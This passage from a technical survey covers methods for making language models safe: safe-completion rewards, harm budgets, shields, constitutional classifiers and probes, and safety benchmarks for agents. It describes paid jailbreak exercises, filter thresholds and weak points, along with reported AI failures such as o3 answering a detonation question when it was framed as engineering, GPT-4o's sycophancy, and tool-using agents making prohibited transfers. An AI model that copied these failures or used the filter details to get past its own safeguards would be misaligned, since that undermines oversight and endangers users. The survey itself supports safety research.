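Safe-completions build on deliberative alignment. Yuan and colleagues introduce them with a failure of o3. They asked o3 for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave detailed figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. o3 had been trained to decide whether to refuse, and its decision depended on how suspicious the request sounded.

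A choice between answering and refusing also works poorly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. A model could refuse all virology questions, including those from students, or answer them and risk revealing dangerous details.

OpenAI therefore rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for a crime, and is now whether the reply would make the crime materially easier to commit. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a usable procedure. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

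Supervised training teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a safe-completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = h × s

where s is a safety score and h a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully follows the policy has an s of 1, a serious or definite violation has an s of 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The score h can be high for either of two reasons. The reply may do what the user asked, or it may help indirectly by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting something safe.

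### A product, a sum and a budget

The earlier pair of replies shows how this differs from adding scores. The reward model gave the refusal 1.0 and the harmful answer 2.5. Dividing both by 2.5 gives helpfulness scores of 0.4 and 1. Suppose their safety scores are 1 and 0.1. The table adds a third reply, an overview with slightly more detail than the policy allows. The last two columns show a weighted sum, h + w × s.

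| Reply | h | s | h × s | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Detailed overview | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Harmful answer | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The product is 0.40 for the refusal and 0.10 for the harmful answer, so it ranks the refusal higher. The sum ranks the refusal higher only if w is above two thirds, so the designer has to find a suitable weight.

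Suppose instead that a budget limits the average of 1 − s to 0.09. The policy with the highest average helpfulness then gives the harmful answer 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. It would give the harmful answer less often under a lower budget and never under a budget of zero. The best policy under the product never gives the harmful answer, because each reply is rewarded separately and other safe replies cannot offset a harmful one.

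The overview resembles policy B, the partly compliant option that is not the best choice under any fixed penalty. No value of w makes the overview the best reply under the sum, but it is narrowly the best under the product. This suits a method meant to encourage partial answers. But the product is not a strict constraint, because it gives a higher reward to a reply with a small violation than to a refusal with none. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe their aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy.

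The product still has an implicit weight. Since log(h × s) = log h + log s, it ranks replies exactly as a sum of logarithms with a weight of 1 would, so halving the safety score cancels out a doubling of helpfulness. A designer who wanted more caution could use h × s², which gives the refusal 0.40 and the overview 0.31. The scale of the safety score matters for the same reason. If the safety model mistakenly gave the harmful answer 0.5 instead of 0.1, that answer would score 0.50, higher than both alternatives.

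The product's clearest advantage is that it gives useless replies no reward. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0 and a safety of 1 scores 0 under the product. Under a sum, it gets full credit for safety, and under a budget, it uses none of it, much like the Safety Gym robots that stayed within their limit without doing the task.

### What safe-completions changed

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completions in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with each method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is a more realistic test but less controlled, because the two models differ in much more than safety training.

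Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade four replies to each. In the controlled experiment, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably mild. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

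In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. The score covers only safe replies. A bare refusal gets 1, a reply that adds safety education gets 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives gets 3. Safe-completion training rewards these additions, so the metric partly measures whether the model learned the new style. OpenAI's 2024 rules, by contrast, called for hard refusals that contained only an apology and a statement of inability.

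An evaluation by outside reviewers is more informative. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The helpfulness column shows how often they found each model's reply more helpful than its counterpart's, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
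| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers found the safe-completion models much more helpful and somewhat safer. In the controlled experiment, the share of replies they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a grader put 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies in the two most harmful of four categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This lower severity is consistent with a reward that, like Safe RLHF's cost model, distinguishes serious violations from mild ones. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

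These results support the training method as a whole, not the formula in particular. The controlled comparison changed the example answers and the reward together, and Yuan and colleagues did not test a product against a sum or a budget. Most of the gain might come from giving credit for indirect help, whichever of the three is used. A sum would also score a general overview that fully follows the policy above a refusal, because the overview is equally safe and more helpful.

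Some later researchers have been stricter about refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also aims for replies that explain and offer safe alternatives, but it changes only the content of refusals, not when the model refuses.

### What laboratories disclose about multipliers and budgets

Yuan and colleagues cite Safe RLHF and its Lagrangian constraint as earlier work on balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. But neither their paper nor the one on rule-based rewards describes using a budget or an adaptive multiplier for harm.

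OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5's training included safe-completions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more open about how rewards are weighted. It explains that training combines many reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It withdrew the update within days.

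This is a known weakness of weighted sums. Suppose an honest reply scores 3 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 1. If a new signal adds 1 to the honest reply and 4 to the flattering one, the totals become 4 and 5, and the flattering reply ranks higher even though the main signal and its weight haven't changed.

With a limit on flattery, by contrast, the multiplier would have risen until flattery was back within the limit. But this would have required a measure of flattery, and OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the other evaluations and the user tests looked good.

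Microsoft AI also describes a combined reward for its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. The model's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), calls balancing safety and helpfulness a key technical challenge. The company trained separate specialist models for scientific reasoning, for coding, and for helpfulness and safety. According to the company's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, a single reward counts both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects and combines them according to the severity of the potential harm. This sounds closer to penalizing both kinds of mistake than to setting a budget for either.

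Other accounts concern the choice of training data. Yuan and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer replies that are more helpful and also follow its policy, which implicitly balances the two aims. In an undated post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that adding a small amount of data on beneficial traits to reinforcement learning improved a model's compliance with its specification and its results on safety evaluations.

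None of these descriptions mentions a budget for harm or a multiplier that adjusts to meet one. But they come from only three companies, and laboratories don't publish their full training recipes, so a laboratory could be using a multiplier without disclosing it.

Academic researchers have applied multipliers to over-refusal as well as to harm. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) concerns steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activations. The method strengthens refusals of harmful requests and uses a separate multiplier to limit refusals of harmless ones. In a representative run, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct began with more false refusals than the limit allowed. The multiplier rose over the first 150 steps, bringing false refusals down, then levelled off once the model roughly met the limit.

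## Output filters: from action shields to classifiers on model text

After training with rewards or budgets, a model may still produce a harmful reply, which an output filter can catch. For small agents, researchers could prove, under certain assumptions, that a filter would prevent every violation. Filters on language models come with no such proof, but a company can change them without retraining the model. In 2026, Anthropic used this flexibility to release a single model with two levels of safeguards.

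### A shield for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call their filter a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. One of their examples is a controller that learns to run a hot water tank cheaply. The tank can hold 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

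The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, which can describe which conditions must always hold and which events must follow others. A program combines the rules with a simplified model of the tank and treats the result as a game. The environment chooses how much water flows, and the controller chooses the valve position and loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program finds every situation from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these situations.

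The shield therefore acts well before a violation. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so when the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. An agent that learned from penalties would have to overflow the tank a few times to discover the same limits.

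A shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents kept to the rules and usually learned faster than unshielded ones, though in Seaquest the shield did not affect performance. In one grid world, a shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never did.

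When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the replacement. The designer can punish the agent for the rejected action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Or the designer can credit the rejected action with the reward the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, since it never experiences that action's consequences. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

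### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues added a filter, which they called a normative supervisor, to a Pac-Man agent that had learned to play by ordinary reinforcement learning. According to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), the supervisor encodes the norms and the current state of the game in a deontic logic that allows rules with exceptions, such as "birds usually fly". A theorem prover then checks whether the agent complies with the norms.

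The designer can change the norm by editing a rule. "Vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghosts, while "vegetarian" Pac-Man may not eat the blue one. Noothigattu and colleagues would have needed new demonstrations for the second norm. The supervisor also has no weight to tune, because it rejects the same moves however many points a ghost is worth.

The norm can also be more abstract. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent. Further rules state that eating a person is not benevolent and extend this to eating a ghost. An observer can read in these rules how the general duty leads to the ban on eating ghosts, which is impossible with a learned reward.

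But checking moves as they come up can be too late. A ghost can run into Pac-Man and get eaten even if Pac-Man stands still. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* therefore adds a rule against stopping where this could happen, and acknowledges that Pac-Man may still eat a ghost. Similarly, Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge.

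### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee depends on a correct model of the world. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank. The proof does not cover this case, because the game counts any event the model ruled out as a win for the controller. After such an event, the shield no longer guarantees safety.

A program must also be able to check the norm in every state. A sensor can measure the water level, but nobody has a formula that is true exactly when a paragraph helps someone commit a crime, or a model that predicts what a reader will do with it. A chatbot filter therefore needs a learned classifier, like the cost model in Safe RLHF.

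Filtering is easier for chatbots than for cars in one respect, because a safe action is always available. A chatbot can stop writing at any point, whereas a car can't stop instantly. The filter only has to act before the user reads something dangerous, because it can't take back text already on the screen.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) was an early classifier of this kind. It is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned to check users' prompts and chatbots' replies against a list of risk categories. Developers can adapt the list by changing the classifier's instructions.

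*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a more recent open classifier and argues that a list of categories labels data without defining the border between safe and unsafe. Its written rules, called a constitution, also state what to allow, such as journalism, defensive analysis and support for victims. Developers can use these rules to generate harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent. Such examples should reduce keyword errors like those *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found in the Safe RLHF cost model.

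Anthropic had already trained classifiers from a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give examples from their rules on chemical weapons. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless list. They turned the rules into training data as follows:

1. A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests that cover all the categories, and then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
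2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples, and a language model adds new attempts to get around safeguards.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifier learns what most conversations look like.

Mu and colleagues used similar synthetic replies to fit the weights of a reward, but here the data train a separate classifier. If a new danger appears, developers can edit the rules, generate new data and retrain the classifier without changing the chatbot.

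### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Sharma and colleagues use an input classifier on the user's prompt and an output classifier on the reply. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Each reply in the training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the classifier has to predict the probability of harm, p, at every token. The loss at each token is −log p for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. At the start of training, p is the classifier's prediction at that token. Sharma and colleagues then gradually replace it with the highest prediction up to that token, because one high prediction anywhere in a reply is enough to stop it.

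Suppose the classifier's predictions for a harmless reply are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the last token, the loss is 0.22 if p is the current prediction and 1.20 if p is the highest so far. Using the highest prediction penalizes the brief false alarm more heavily, which matches its effect on the user.

The thresholds determine how cautious the filter is. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping needless refusals within set limits. One limit allowed the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. This is a constrained problem like the one in Safe RLHF with the roles reversed, since the limits apply to over-refusal and the filter catches as much harm as it can within them.

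### A test with paid attackers

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the classifiers guarded it. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field.

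Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. If a process had ten steps and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer for each, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real attackers can retry the steps that fail, so this calculation overstates the protection.

None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When answers needed detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues think many of the partial successes exploited the automatic grader and were less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to succeed completely, but this was because of a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens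 reach the user after the classifier raised an alarm.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to release it. The test shows that a very cautious filter is hard to break, which would be more surprising if the filter were usable.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards.

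| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Harmlessness training | about 14% |
| Harmlessness training and input classifier | 2% |
| Harmlessness training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is probably low because many participants had reworded the questions so much that even a full answer was no longer harmful. Training removed only 2 of the remaining 16 points, but the sample understates its effect because the participants were attacking a model that already had this training. They had little reason to send the blunt requests that the training stops. In the table, the classifiers caught most of what the training missed.

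Sharma and colleagues also built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless topics. They tested it on thousands of automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons, using techniques that were absent from the training data. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with harmlessness training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. In 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so, as with Llama 2-Chat, the average over all users understates the effect on people whose harmless questions are closest to harmful ones.

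The two tests do not show how well the version that users could tolerate resists human attackers, because it faced only automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human attacks targeted the version that refused too much.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a redesigned filter and further attacks by people. An output classifier that sees only the reply can miss harm that is apparent only alongside the question, so they introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the growing reply together. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

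To reduce computation, they used two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so the small classifier can be oversensitive.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes large lists of numbers called activations, and the probe turns them into a probability of harm:

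p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations at the current token, and w and b are learned. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already computed a. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

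The probe also has to learn token-by-token predictions from one label per exchange. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful later. An ordinary loss pushes the prediction for the opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores z over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm, and weight the loss at each point in proportion to e^z. A point with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

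When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

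| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the earlier system added about a quarter to the computation needed to run a chatbot, as in Sharma and colleagues' test, the new one would add less than 1%.

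The evidence on robustness is weaker because it comes from very few successful attacks. Participants found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final one. If weaknesses turn up at random and the final system were no better than the earlier one, participants would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one. If it were no better than the two classifiers in stages, the chance would be about 48%. The tests also differed in their chatbots, questions and payments.

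In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no participant got all eight questions answered at half the usual detail. Nobody in the paid program had found a jailbreak that did this for the two-classifier system either, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the earlier system. They emphasize the larger drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

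Other laboratories use similar designs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic and, only if it is, runs a classifier that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses several studies in which probes screen conversations for a model that uses more compute than they do.

### One request under training and under a filter

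A system administrator might ask a chatbot for code that exploits a known flaw in a web server, to check whether the company's own server is vulnerable. A criminal could send the same message.

A model given safe-completion training would probably explain the flaw and how to check whether the server has the fix, without writing the code. This behaviour is part of the model's weights, so training it can also change how the model answers related requests, sometimes unintentionally.

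If a filter is the only safeguard, the model learns nothing from the request. It starts to write the code, the classifier flags it, and the system cuts off the reply. The administrator sees a truncated reply or a block notice, either of which is less useful than an explanation of the flaw.

A filter is much easier to adjust. If the classifier gives the code a score of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the developer can raise the threshold to 0.7 and the administrator will get the code the same day. The criminal will get it too, and other exchanges that score between 0.5 and 0.7 will also get through. Alternatively, the developer can keep the threshold at 0.5 for the public and switch off the filter for verified organizations. To do this through training, the developer would have to train a second version of the model or teach it to recognize which users have permission.

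Developers can enforce the filter only on models they run themselves. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter out, whereas trained refusals come with the weights, though further training can remove them.

### One model, two releases

Anthropic began releasing its most capable models in this way in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas.

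When Fable 5's safeguards catch a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this applies to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities, and Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the dangerous ones. This resembles a shield placed after the agent, with a weaker policy supplying the replacement action. The administrator would still get an answer, but from a less capable model.

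Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively, that they sometimes caught harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Five percent is 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate of the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. Still, extending a filter from weapons alone to much of cybersecurity and biology can make it noticeable to users when almost nobody noticed it before.

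Anthropic changed the filter within weeks. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned around 1 July with new safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in "over 99% of cases". This is a strong result against a known attack, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new ones.

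Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, released on 1 September, calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of one model. Mythos 5.1's safeguards were more permissive for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. At release, only certain US organizations could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company kept the same arrangement for both models on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research and tasks such as the penetration testing the administrator wanted. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

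In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop can't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the filter let more harmful requests through. Distinguishing fewer needless blocks from more missed attacks requires a test that counts both.

The newest filters are somewhat harder to separate from the model than these releases suggest. A text classifier can guard any chatbot, but a probe reads one model's activations, so developers have to fit a new probe whenever they retrain the chatbot.

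## Agents that act over many steps, from text games to tool use

A filter on a chatbot can act at any time before the user reads the reply. When a language model works as an agent, it calls tools such as a terminal, a browser or a payment system, reads the results and decides what to do next. The filter then has to act before a tool call runs, because one step later the agent may already have sent an e-mail or deleted a file. Such an agent also makes many decisions in a row, as the agents in Pac-Man and Safety Gym did.

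### Forty steps and one score

Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of breaking a norm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will break the norm at least once in 63% of 200-step tasks. A limit of 0.005 violations per step allows an average of one violation per 200-step task.

A step that is harmless by itself can also be harmful in context. Suppose an agent downloads a customer list to correct the addresses in it, and thirty steps later publishes its working folder so that a colleague can see the code. A cost model that scores one action at a time would miss the leak, because each action is normal by itself. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing tool-using agents, describes similar failures, such as changing stored data without asking for confirmation or breaking a rule on disclosure over several turns.

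Training then has to find the steps that caused it. Many researchers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt, or run, gets an advantage:

advantage = (score of the run − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which each run receives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end and all its actions share one advantage. Suppose eight runs of a 40-step task all finish, but one leaks the list and scores 0 while the others score 1. The leaking run has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have 0.38 each. These advantages roughly cancel out for steps that all eight runs share. But any harmless step that only the leaking run took is penalized as much as the upload that leaked the list.

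PPO-Lagrangian learns a value function for cost, so it could penalize an action for making a later violation more likely. GRPO doesn't learn value functions, and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses it partly for that reason, since it is more stable and needs fewer samples. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, finds that assigning credit gets harder as runs become more complex. It covers 31 methods designed at least partly for agents.

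### A conscience for text adventures

Researchers studied moral behaviour over many steps in text games before language models could use tools reliably. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 text adventures from Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. Over six months, annotators read more than 400,000 lines of source code, marked the morally relevant events and rated how bad each was from 1 to 3 (theft is a 2, murder a 3). When experts played for the highest score, 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral.

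The baseline agent, CALM, uses the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands. A second network estimates Q(c, a), the points that command a will lead to in context c. Hendrycks and colleagues added an "artificial conscience", a language model called RoBERTa that they had fine-tuned on moral judgments about everyday situations. It reads each command as a short sentence, such as "I steal lamp.", and scores how immoral it is. If the score passes a threshold, the agent uses a lower value:

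Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10

The deduction is so large that it effectively bans the command, so the conscience is more like a shield than an ordinary fixed penalty, except that it blocks commands using a learned classifier.

The immorality column below adds up the ratings of all the agent's acts that harmed others in an episode.

| Agent | Immorality | Points earned, % of those available |
|---|---|---|
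| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| CALM, penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| CALM with conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| CALM with a perfect moral judge | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% and barely lowered the agent's score. (Hendrycks and colleagues also report a 64% reduction in the text, which doesn't match their tables.) Two of the 25 games account for about half of the reduction, and immorality rose in three. The moral judge was the weak part, answering only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. When Hendrycks and colleagues used their own annotations as the judge, nearly all the immoral acts disappeared.

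However, the agent had few points to lose because it earned less than 4% of those available. The experts avoided most unnecessary immoral acts and still accumulated 14.12 points of immorality, so finishing the games seems to require some. A more capable agent would probably have had to give up more game points to avoid such acts.

The conscience also scores only the command, so "I push button." gets the same score whether the button opens a door or floods a room with people in it. Hendrycks and colleagues tried deducting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act instead. This worked less well: even with the perfect judge, immorality was 1.26 rather than 0.13. But they point out that a reward penalty can account for an action's consequences, which are sometimes needed to judge it.

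### Points and harm in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player chooses actions from a list. Labels on more than 572,000 scenarios mark ethical violations such as deception and killing, harm to other characters' well-being, and gains in power such as money or social influence. A program adds these up over the story.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several agents on ten of the games. One learned only to score points. Another, designed by Pan and colleagues, also had an artificial conscience, which lowered the value of actions that a classifier considered harmful while the agent was learning. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves a trained agent unchanged and mixes its choices with a classifier's during play:

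π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

The value of α ranges from 0, where the agent alone determines the choice, to 1, where the classifier alone does. The table scales violations and power so that a random player scores 100 on each.

| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
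| Classifier during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The conscience reduced the agent's points by 7% and its violations by 35%, which eliminated about nine tenths of the violations in excess of random play. Adding the classifier during play reduced violations slightly further but cut points by nearly half at α = 0.5. An agent that trains with the penalty can look for other ways to score, whereas a classifier added later disrupts a strategy the agent learned without it. The mixture also shifts probabilities among harmless choices. The comparison isn't exact, because each agent with a play-time classifier targeted one kind of violation and the table averages their results.

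Llama 2 scored barely more points than random play, so its low violation count is weak evidence of restraint.

Mujtaba and colleagues also found that deception and spying tended to increase as killing and physical harm decreased. They think this is because the alternative to a serious wrong in the stories is often a milder one. A designer who limits only violence might therefore get a more deceptive agent.

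### Safe words and unsafe actions

Today's tool-using agents usually start from chat models with safety training, but a model that follows a rule in conversation may break it when it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two open models on the same prompts and rules, with and without tools. In text alone, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary cases, 82% of complex ones and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B followed the rules in the ordinary cases but broke them in 76% of the ambiguous ones. These models are old and the newest agents may do much better, but a developer would have to test what those agents do with tools to find out.

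### A budget for a whole consultation

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model act as a general practitioner and treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process. In each consultation, the model has at most ten turns, in which it can question a simulated patient, examine them, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer them to a specialist. The 2,428 cases come from real visits that senior physicians checked.

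The reward measures whether the diagnosis, the treatment and the decision to refer were right. One cost counts safety failures, which include treating a patient who needed a specialist and referring one who didn't. A second cost covers the length of the consultation and the price of the tests. Each cost has its own limit on the total per consultation, averaged over patients.

Before any extra training, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the required referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of referrals but failed to manage 71.8% of the patients it should have treated itself. Failing to treat these patients is the agent's version of over-refusal, because an agent can avoid missing referrals by referring everyone.

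Chen and colleagues then trained an agent with GRPO and a Lagrange multiplier. It did better than an agent trained without constraints, but it still had safety failures at a rate they consider far from clinically acceptable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such budgets limit only an average, so even an agent that met the limit could fail individual patients.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter limit, though on the price of tool calls rather than on harm. A run's reward is the quality of its answer if the total cost is within budget and zero otherwise, so a cheap run can't make up for an expensive one. The paper considers training directly on this reward impractical because the agent has too many possible actions to explore and credit is too hard to assign. For example, if all eight runs in a GRPO group went over budget, they would all score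 zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The paper instead leaves the model unchanged and uses a learned simulation of the tools to guide its choices.

### How GRPO can cancel a multiplier

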